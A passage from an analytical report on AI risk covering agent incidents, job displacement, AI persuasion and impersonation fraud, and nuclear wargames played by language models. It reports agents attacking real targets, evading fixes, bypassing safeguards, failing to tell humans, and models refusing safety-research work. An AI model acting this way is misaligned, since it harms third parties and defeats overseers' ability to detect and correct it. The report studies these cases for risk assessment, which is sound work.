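Some direct tests have been encouraging. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to help. The evidence is independent, but the models tested are older than those in the July incidents.

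In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, automated researchers (AI systems that do alignment research) mitigated all ten failures they were assigned. If this works more widely, safety research could speed up along with everything else. But mitigating a failure does not fully remove it. Someone also has to identify a failure before assigning it to a researcher, and OpenAI went two months without recognising the one that mattered.

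### Early signs or ordinary faults

One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one. There are good reasons to see it as an early sign of something worse. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them work, and companies want AGI to do long, hard jobs. The agents also got around OpenAI's repairs within about a day. In September, after two months of extra security work, another internal OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet.

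The attack also gives reason to doubt that AI systems will police each other. Hundreds of agents saw what was happening and none of them told a person, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI says that a separate model assigned to review agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. That is a more realistic test of the idea, though again OpenAI ran it.

People who see the incident as a case of ordinary security faults can point to the unusual conditions. OpenAI combined impossible tasks, very long runs, reduced safeguards and a shared service that thousands of agents could write to, and it can change all of these. The agents also misjudged how OpenAI would grade them, sometimes interfered with each other and never achieved their goals. Other industries have accidents like this, report on them and become safer.

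That comparison works as long as the accidents are survivable. The Hugging Face agents had no plan to harm anyone, and OpenAI shut their model down within days of finding out. A superintelligence that disregarded the rules as readily might foresee the shutdown and prevent it. The incidents undercut one assumption behind the rejection of premise 2, that a developer would surely notice if its systems got out. They don't show that such a superintelligence is coming, or that it would pursue anything fatal to humanity.

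The evidence modestly supports premise 2. It shows that capable systems can do serious things that nobody asked for, and that a leading company can miss this for weeks. It does not settle whether developers' fixes will keep pace as the systems improve.

### Which trends would matter

The number of incidents is a poor measure of how well models behave. Anthropic found its three incidents only because it looked for them, and companies run more agents every year. If a company runs ten times as many agents and each is half as likely to misbehave, it will have five times as many incidents even though its models behave better. The rate per run is more informative, provided that the conditions stay the same. Anthropic's rate was about 1 run in 23,500 and AISI's was 1 in 12, but these can't be compared directly because all of AISI's agents had internet access and few of Anthropic's used it.

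AISI could repeat its challenge on each new generation of models, with solvable tasks and a clear instruction to leave real people alone. If the rate of attacks on real targets falls towards zero and stays there as models get more capable, what happened in the summer of 2026 will look like ordinary faults. If stronger models keep attacking real targets despite clear instructions, faults in the set-up will no longer explain much of this behaviour.

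How models react to learning that a target is real may matter even more. Anthropic's newest model stopped, and it would be encouraging if later ones stopped sooner and reported what they found. It would be a bad sign if models began hiding their actions from people as well as from automated graders, because developers would then see fewer incidents even as the problem got worse.

The best measure of the developers themselves is how quickly they detect misbehaviour by their systems. In July, OpenAI took about 11 days from the start of the second message board to raise an effective alarm, and a victim had already gone public by then. Developers are learning faster than their models if they begin to catch such behaviour within minutes, before it reaches anyone else, but not if victims keep finding out first.

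Even a very low failure rate might be too high for a system that could do irreversible harm. If each run had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a million independent runs would have a 63% chance of at least one. The runs may also not be independent, since one agent's discovery spread to all the others through the message board within hours.

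## Replacement of human workers

Job losses are the nearer-term harm that follows most directly from what the companies say they are building. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", so a company that succeeds will have built something that can do most people's jobs. Brockman and Sutskever repeated the definition in *The OpenAI Mission* in 2019, on the day OpenAI announced its capped-profit company.

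An AI system could be able to do a job without replacing the person who does it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, for example, allows a system to cost up to five times as much as human labour. A system that did an accountant's work at four times her salary could meet that definition, but few employers would replace her with it. The definitions therefore guarantee only that AGI could do most paid work, and whether people lose that work depends largely on how much the AI costs.

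AI developers would profit from replacing workers. Suppose a clerk costs her employer $60,000 a year, and a system that does the same work costs its developer $10,000 to run. If the developer charges any price between those amounts, it and the employer both gain, and the clerk loses her job. But developers can also sell tools that make the clerk better at her job. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become* cites Anthropic's figures from January 2026, which show that Claude helped a person do a task in 52% of sampled conversations and that the person handed the task over to Claude in 45%.

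### What the companies have forecast

In 2025 Amodei warned in an Axios interview that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise US unemployment to as much as 20% within five years. Altman had said in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop". The economist Garicano quotes both men in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off* and sees no sign yet of the job losses they predicted. He puts unemployment at 4.1%, half a percentage point higher than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

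Amodei's five years run until 2030, so he may still be right, but unemployment would have to rise by about 16 percentage points in under four years. He also said only that AI "could" cause this, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. When he repeated the warning in November 2025, he admitted the scale and timing were difficult to predict, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*.

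Amodei's own staff disagree about how worried to be. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, who wrote in July 2026 that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". The headline overstates the conflict, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei the future. In November Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, went further than Amodei. Speaking for himself, Lin said he thinks it very likely that almost everyone will become "permanently unemployable", and that he expects AI to match top experts in nearly every field by about the end of 2027. Anthropic itself set out three possible levels of disruption in September. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) covered them under a headline that gave a four-year timeframe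 for the losses.

### The 19% gap

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI may already have left some people without work. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, those firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

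Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest, there would be about 110 young people in them for every 100 at the start, rather than 89. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this difference as a 19% shortfall.

The 19% gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more. It doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs, and employment of the whole age group fell by only about 2%. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

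The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with tasks they do themselves. This is some evidence that AI is contributing to the decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. When they adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt educated young people. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of its real effect.

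The gap between 2022 and 2024 was also much smaller in a large national government survey, at about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP records. ADP's clients in the study are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the 19% is not a national estimate.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame the fall in hiring of beginners on remote work, which affected the same occupations as AI. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both AI exposure and working from home, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom for both. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and can slow their learning, so firms have less reason to hire them.

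Lambert and Schindler collected records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they examined AI and remote work separately, a large increase in exposure to either one predicted that the junior share of new hires would fall by about 5 percentage points by 2025. For remote work, a large increase means the difference in exposure between a construction carpenter and a financial analyst. When they estimated the two effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

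The timing also supports those who blame remote work rather than AI. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post on the blog forklightning, notes that the junior share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes work by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower pay for new workers in remote-work occupations and no consistent harm from AI.

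Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that accounting for remote work only reduces their gap from 18 points to 15, and that the gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They suspect the two teams' results differ because Lambert and Schindler used different data, drawn from online professional profiles and job advertisements.

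AI can't explain a decline that began before ChatGPT. But remote work alone doesn't easily explain why the gap in the ADP records kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Both could be contributing. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI, and say their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

### Graduates, firms and managers

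Unemployment data don't suggest that AI is shutting graduates out of work altogether. If it were, their unemployment should have risen much faster than other people's. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment among young American graduates rose over the three years to 2026, but that it also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a study by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates relative to others.

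These findings are compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who hoped to write software but took a job in a shop counts as employed, though she may be considerably worse off. Employers in a profession can therefore stop hiring beginners without much effect on the unemployment rate.

Only 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in September 2023, according to *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, published by Employ America, so AI is unlikely to have caused earlier changes in graduate employment. The bureau changed its question in November 2025, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes, so its later figures are not directly comparable with the 2023 figure. The share of firms using AI is also a poor guide to how many jobs it affects, because a company with 50,000 staff counts the same as one with five.

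Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to lead them to hire fewer people over the next two years, especially beginners. In an experiment within the survey, some managers considered a need for extra staff to do standardised tasks, while others considered tasks that required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. This gives beginners some protection for now, but people usually learn to do harder tasks by doing easier ones first.

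### More code, but not much more software

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, so their work offers early evidence of how AI affects output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

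Developers who used all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The number of new apps generally grew in four large app stores, but total use of new apps did not.

Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck, because somebody still has to review the code, test it and decide what is worth releasing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strong the effect is. Let *A* be the amount of code, *H* the human work that follows, and

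output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponents follow from the 0.25, and the equal weights are illustrative. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, so does output. Raising *A* alone to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output to only 1.24. Even an infinite amount of code would raise it to only 1.26.

The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it can't measure quality directly. A bottleneck also doesn't guarantee that programmers will keep their jobs. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer told Eastwood that an obvious first step for companies is to make teams smaller.

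### Wages when no human step is left

All of this evidence comes from AI systems that still need people. AGI, by definition, would not need them for most work. In the model above, people limit output because *H* stays at 1. If machines also did the human part, and *A* and *H* both rose tenfold, output would rise tenfold. While people limit output, their work can become more valuable, because each hour of review releases more finished software. Workers lose that protection once a machine can do the review. A reassuring labour market in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how workers would fare with AGI, although slow adoption could delay the change.

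Economists disagree about whether workers could still earn a living if machines could do their jobs. The pessimistic argument is that employers would have no financial reason to pay a worker more than the cost of a machine that does her job equally well. Suppose an accountant earns $5,000 a month. A machine that costs $8,000 a month doesn't threaten her wage, but if the cost falls to $2,000, that becomes the most she can expect to earn. At $500, she can't earn enough to live on. She could still find work at that wage, so pay might fall before unemployment rises.

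Optimists reply that the cost of using a machine includes what it could earn doing other work. If computing power is scarce, and the chips needed to do an accountant's job could earn $10,000 a month designing drugs, their owner won't rent them out to do accounts for less. The accountant could then earn up to $10,000 a month, which might be more than she earned before, even though a machine can do her job.

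That reply works only while computing power is scarce. If companies can keep adding machines at $500 a month each, competition will push the rent on a machine down towards $500, and the ceiling will fall with it. Energy or land might run short first and keep machines expensive, but a shortage of either would also raise the accountant's heating and housing costs. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose work METR cites, have modelled this kind of race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

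The ceiling also doesn't apply where customers want a human, as they may with a priest or a footballer. Lin expects manual work to last longer than office work because replacing it requires robots and factories, according to Kiến Thức's *Nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic cảnh báo AI có thể xóa sổ*. People could also be rich without working if everyone owned a share of the machines, but most people now own very little.

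### What job losses would show about the companies

If AI replaced millions of workers, that would be evidence for premise 1, that AGI may come soon, but not by itself for premise 4, that the public can't rely on the companies. The companies have said openly what they are trying to build, and their customers would decide whom to dismiss. An honest and careful company could put just as many people out of work.

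How AI companies treat people who lose their jobs to AI would be evidence of whether the companies can be trusted. OpenAI's charter commits it to using its influence so that AGI benefits everyone and does not "unduly concentrate power", and says its primary duty is to humanity. Those promises will be expensive to keep if most income starts going to the owners of AI systems. A company that had made such promises would break them if it lobbied against sharing the gains, and would earn some trust if it campaigned for a tax on itself.

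AI companies have so far paid little towards sharing the gains from AI. Amodei has suggested that governments could tax AI companies, and in July 2026 Anthropic pledged $200 million for research on the labour market and possible remedies, such as income support and retraining. That is about 0.2% of the $93.5 billion that its share offering raised in November. The pledge is much too small to show what Anthropic would do if sharing the gains became costly.

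Even a company that treated displaced workers badly might be careful about extinction. Its executives can get rich by replacing clerks, but they would die with everyone else in an extinction, so they have a selfish reason to prevent one but not to protect clerks. Indifference to workers would show that a company puts profit ahead of other people's interests. It would be weaker evidence that the company would gamble with its leaders' own lives, because that depends more on how those leaders judge the danger and how much pressure they face from rivals.

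## Disinformation and impersonation

Disinformation and impersonation usually begin with someone who misuses an AI system to deceive people, so they also show how developers deal with customers who mean harm. By contrast, an employer who replaces clerks with AI is using the product as its developer intended.

Disinformation works only if someone produces false content, the content reaches people, and they believe it. Impersonation takes a convincing copy of a person and one victim who acts on it. AI has clearly made it cheaper to write false stories and copy voices. It is less clear whether AI helps false stories reach people or changes many minds.

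### Chatbots against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade others for sport or for a living. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that tried to change their rating, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

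The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion, beyond the control group | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
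| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

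In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage probably came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

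Participants were hardly better than chance at telling which persuaders had made things up, and false claims were about as closely associated with changes of opinion as true ones. This gives reason to doubt that audiences would see through an AI that lies.

But the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might do much better than a champion debater. The experiments therefore show that AI is very good at persuading people in text conversations they have agreed to have.

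### What makes a model persuasive

An earlier study helps to explain which models persuade best. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They estimated how much several changes would add to a model's effect on opinion:

- Ten times as much computing power in training added 1.6 points.
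- An instruction to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points, compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive.
- Different post-training (the training that comes after a model has learned from its main body of text) made one version of GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than another.
- Information about the individual user added only 0.4 points.

The last result is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring propaganda to each of them. The third result suggests that a developer can make its model much more persuasive with an ordinary update.

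People with far less money can also make a model more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change a user's mind most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small Llama model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist who builds such a system can ignore the safeguards on OpenAI's or Anthropic's products.

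More persuasive models were often less accurate. The share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the other version. When the researchers told the more persuasive version to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one Llama model to use made-up information, it did not become more persuasive. Models that make more claims seem to get more of them wrong, without becoming less persuasive as a result.

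### Passing as a person

Impersonation, unlike persuasion, requires the victim to believe that they are dealing with a human being, and usually a particular one. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested whether an AI could pass for a human, though not for a particular one. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The study analysed 1,023 games, played by students and online workers.

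When researchers told GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture, judges picked it as the human over a real person 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Without those instructions, the figure was 36%. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which shows that they weren't just guessing.

Judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots often were not consistently better at spotting them. Most judges made small talk, but the most accurate ones said something bizarre or tried a trick, such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions.

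Jones and Bergen tested only whether a model could pass as a human in text, and their participants knew that they might be talking to a machine. A fraudster's target hasn't been warned, which makes him easier to fool, but he may know the person being impersonated, which makes him harder to fool. To pass as a particular boss or daughter, a fraudster also needs to copy a voice or a face.

### Arup and Marco Rubio

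In mid-January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, telling him to carry out a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first but joined a video call on which he seemed to see the officer and other colleagues. They were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. South China Morning Post reported that he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. The transfers totaled HK$200 million, about $25.6 million.

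AI's part in this was fairly small. According to Tech Monitor, police superintendent Baron Chan believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the executives in advance and used AI to add fake voices. If he was right, the fakes were largely prepared recordings and may not have been interactive. The request for secrecy and the pressure from apparent superiors are much older tricks, but without the video the employee might have stayed suspicious.

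He discovered the fraud when he contacted Arup's headquarters, according to the law firm Stewarts. Arup said that its finances were stable and that nobody had broken into its systems. The police had made no arrests when Tech Monitor reported the case. The fraud has become a standard example, but IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* misdates it to 2026. Anyone counting deepfake frauds from news stories could easily count this one twice.

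The impersonation of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, apparently achieved much less. In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name marco.rubio@state.gov. The impostor contacted at least three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left at least two of them voicemails in an AI-generated voice, according to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*. The State Department thought the impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts (KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*).

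On 3 July the department warned its embassies and consulates. Capital Brief reported that the authorities did not know who was responsible. A week after the warning, Goldman (2025) noted that there was no public evidence that the messages had fooled anyone.

In both cases, calling a number the victim already had would have exposed the fake. Ministers have staff who can make that call, but the Arup employee thought he was keeping a secret for his superiors. A soldier who hears a false order in a commander's voice may have no time to call back and check.

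### What the fraud figures show

The best official figures come from the FBI, which counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. Victims made 22,364 complaints that referred to AI and lost $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). PPC Land reports that online crime as a whole led to just over a million complaints and $20.877 billion in reported losses. AI therefore featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average.

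Most of the money went to fake investments. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the $8.6 billion people lost to investment scams was AI-related. These scams can include impersonation, such as a faked celebrity recommending a fund.

That leaves at most $261 million for all other AI-related fraud. IC3, the FBI's centre for online crime complaints, lists losses of $3 billion from compromised business email and $797.9 million from people posing as government officials. Even if all $261 million belonged to those two categories, AI would account for only about 7% of those losses. This suggests that in 2025 most impersonators either didn't use AI or used it without their victims noticing.

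The second possibility is real, and the FBI says its AI figures may be too low. A victim fooled by a good voice clone has no reason to mention AI. But a complaint that does mention AI doesn't show that the fraud would have failed without it.

The Consumer Federation of America puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total. The larger number therefore reflects how rarely people report fraud in general and is not new evidence about AI.

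British figures are less specific. UK Finance, which represents banks, says that losses from fraud in which customers approve the payment themselves rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, and that criminals increasingly use cloned voices and deepfakes. It doesn't say how much of the rise AI caused.

### The case that the fears are overblown

The misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that generative AI would make little difference to misinformation. They expected an increase in misinformation to have little effect because there is already far more of it than people read, and most of its readers belong to a small minority who seek it out. They thought better-made misinformation would also matter little, because existing fakes already serve their purpose without being sophisticated. They argued that tailored messages have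 only modest effects and still have to reach their intended audience.

The evidence from elections so far gives the sceptics some support. Bales, who worries about disinformation mainly because it might combine with other harms, accepts that such campaigns have "plausibly had little impact on election outcomes thus far", citing three 2024 reports by Stockwell and colleagues. He adds that this could change as AI improves.

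The experiments on persuasion confirm the sceptics' third argument, since giving the model information about the user added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, but they weaken the second. Simon, Altay and Mercier were mostly thinking of articles, images and videos, while the 2025 experiments found that a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Doubts about fake news articles therefore don't automatically apply to an AI that argues back.

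The first point still largely holds, because the researchers paid people to take part and so didn't test whether a campaign could find willing listeners. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of opponents who talked to the AI ended up supporting the position it argued for, about 16.5 points more than with human persuaders. At those rates, a campaign that messaged a million opponents of a policy and got 1% to agree to a full conversation would win over 4,800 people with AI and about 3,150 with humans. If it got 2% to talk, humans alone would win over about 6,300, so doubling the number of willing listeners would help more than switching to AI.

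AI does make those conversations cheaper. Ten thousand of them would take human canvassers more than 2,300 hours, which many campaigns could not afford. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they start those conversations themselves. A developer that favoured one side, deliberately or through carelessness, would therefore have an audience that a propagandist lacks. The sceptical argument is strong when applied to an outsider who floods the internet with fakes, but much weaker when applied to the owner of a popular chatbot, so the developers' trustworthiness matters more here than the number of fakes.

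### What the developers can and can't prevent

Developers have the most control over their models' accuracy, and if users can't tell true claims from false ones, nobody else in the conversation is likely to catch a mistake. OpenAI's record in the 2025 experiments was poor. In one of them, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, and the share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which was released over two years earlier. This suggests that OpenAI didn't prioritize accuracy in arguments, or didn't know how to preserve it while changing other things, though it doesn't show that OpenAI wanted a misleading product.

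Safeguards against misuse are harder to design. In the 2026 experiments, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all argued for whatever position the researchers assigned. A rule against this would also stop a charity from using a model to draft an appeal, and a propagandist can ask for help in the same words as a charity. A developer can more easily watch for a customer who runs thousands of accounts under false names. Safeguards on voice cloning are simpler, because a company can require a live recording of the speaker giving consent.

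The 2023 White House commitments included a promise to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks. In one type of text watermark, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into two halves at each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text contains about 50% favoured words. The chance of finding at least 130 favoured words in 200 words of ordinary text is less than 1 in 10,000. But a 20-word message would contain at least 13 favoured words by chance about 13% of the time, so the method needs long texts.

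Anyone can weaken a text watermark by having another model reword the text, and anyone running a downloaded model can leave the watermark out. OpenAI said in August 2024 that it had developed a text watermark and was still considering whether to use it. It cited these weaknesses and the risk of stigmatising people who write in a second language. Those are legitimate reasons for caution, but a company also has a commercial reason not to mark its customers' work.

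Watermarks would do little to counter AI persuasion even if they worked, because researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. They would be more useful against impersonation, because someone who could see that the finance officer on a video call was AI-generated would not make the transfer he requested. This would work only if the video service checked for the watermark and the fraudster had used a tool that adds one.

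Authenticating real messages avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on AI companies' cooperation. After the Rubio case, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the State Department whether it was adopting ways to authenticate its officials' communications. Officials could digitally sign their real messages, so a missing signature would be a warning.

Developers have released persuasive and lifelike models despite knowing about these uses. By itself, this is weak evidence of recklessness, because phone companies also know that fraudsters use their networks. The evidence would be stronger if a company learned that fraudsters were widely using its tool, had a cheap way to stop them and did nothing. Neither the Arup nor the Rubio case can show this about a particular company unless investigators establish whose software the impostors used.

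Releasing models that anyone can download is the hardest decision to defend, because the developer can't withdraw them or monitor their use. But access to such models also let the researchers discover how few resources it takes to make a small model persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 experiments, does not let researchers share most of the transcripts, partly because people could use them to train more persuasive models.

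### How a society-wide effect would show up

If AI is adding to fraud, total losses should grow faster in categories where a copied voice or face helps, such as impersonation of officials and relatives, than in those where it doesn't, such as goods that never arrive. If fraudsters are only replacing old methods with AI, the AI-related share of losses will rise, but category totals will follow their previous trends. The FBI has only one year of AI figures, so its next report will be the first chance to compare. Banks could also record what proportion of attempted frauds succeed, which the FBI can't do.

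An effect on public opinion would be easy to miss. Suppose 10% of voters each have one persuasive conversation with an AI, all favoring the same side. If the conversations happen several months before the election and their effects fade as they did in the experiments, average opinion will have shifted by only about 0.2 points on voting day. If they happen the day before, it will have shifted by about 1.3 points. Even the larger shift is within the margin of error of an ordinary poll of 1,000 people, yet a shift of that size in votes could decide a close election. So although nobody has found an AI effect in past elections, that is weak evidence that there was none.

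Campaigns could measure the effect properly by randomly choosing which voters receive AI conversations and comparing them with the rest. Updates to popular chatbots also offer natural experiments. For example, if an update changes a chatbot's arguments about immigration, and heavy users' views shift in the same direction within weeks while similar non-users' views do not, the chatbot probably caused the shift. Researchers would need the companies' usage records to study this well.

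Surveys should also test whether people still believe genuine recordings. Bales notes that disinformation can do harm by making people distrust reliable information as well as by making them believe lies. If voters dismissed every embarrassing recording as a deepfake, their country would have a serious problem even if fraud losses fell.

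## Military use and the manipulation of armed forces

Warnings about AI and armed forces often treat three separate claims as one: that an AI system could deceive commanders into starting a war, that armed forces could come to depend on systems that escalate conflicts, and that AI companies could drop their own limits to win military contracts. Only the third directly concerns whether companies keep their word.

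### From a forged warning to a launch

For an AI deception to start a nuclear war, roughly five things would have to go wrong:

1. Someone who uses AI, or a misaligned system itself, produces false evidence of an attack.
2. The evidence reaches people who can act on it, through a channel they trust.
3. They check it against other sources and find nothing wrong, or have no time to check.
4. A leader decides to strike before the truth comes out.
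5. The people who control the weapons obey.

Cloned voices and faked video make forgery easier, but a fake missile warning would be harder to deliver than a fake message from an official. The person who impersonated Marco Rubio in 2025 reached foreign ministers through an ordinary messaging app, but missile warnings travel over military networks. A forger would have to break into those networks or corrupt the sensors that feed them.

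A Soviet false alarm shows how human checks can work. On 26 September 1983, early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the warnings. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have caught the mistake if he had missed it.

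AI could weaken checks like these by making them depend on one another. Suppose a false warning has to get past four independent checks, each of which misses one in ten. All four will miss one false warning in 10,000. But if all four rely on the same AI system to interpret the data, one error may get past them together, and the rate could approach one in ten. With ten false warnings a year, the checks could fail almost once a year instead of once every thousand years. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why the radar was useful to Petrov. It worked differently from the satellites, so a forger would have had to fake both, as well as a more believable number of missiles. AI could also improve the checks, for instance by recognising sunlight on clouds.

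Each step of the deception scenario is therefore possible, but neither example is a case of it. No AI was involved in 1983, and the Rubio impostor was apparently not trying to start a war. The last three steps would also have to happen quickly, because an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive and people would soon discover that a warning was false.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

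An AI system that nobody has tampered with could also give an army dangerous advice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

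Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, which makes 21 games:

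- In 20 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. In the other, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns.
- In 16 games (76%), the crisis reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes.
- A model reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule that simulates accidents pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum.
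- No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

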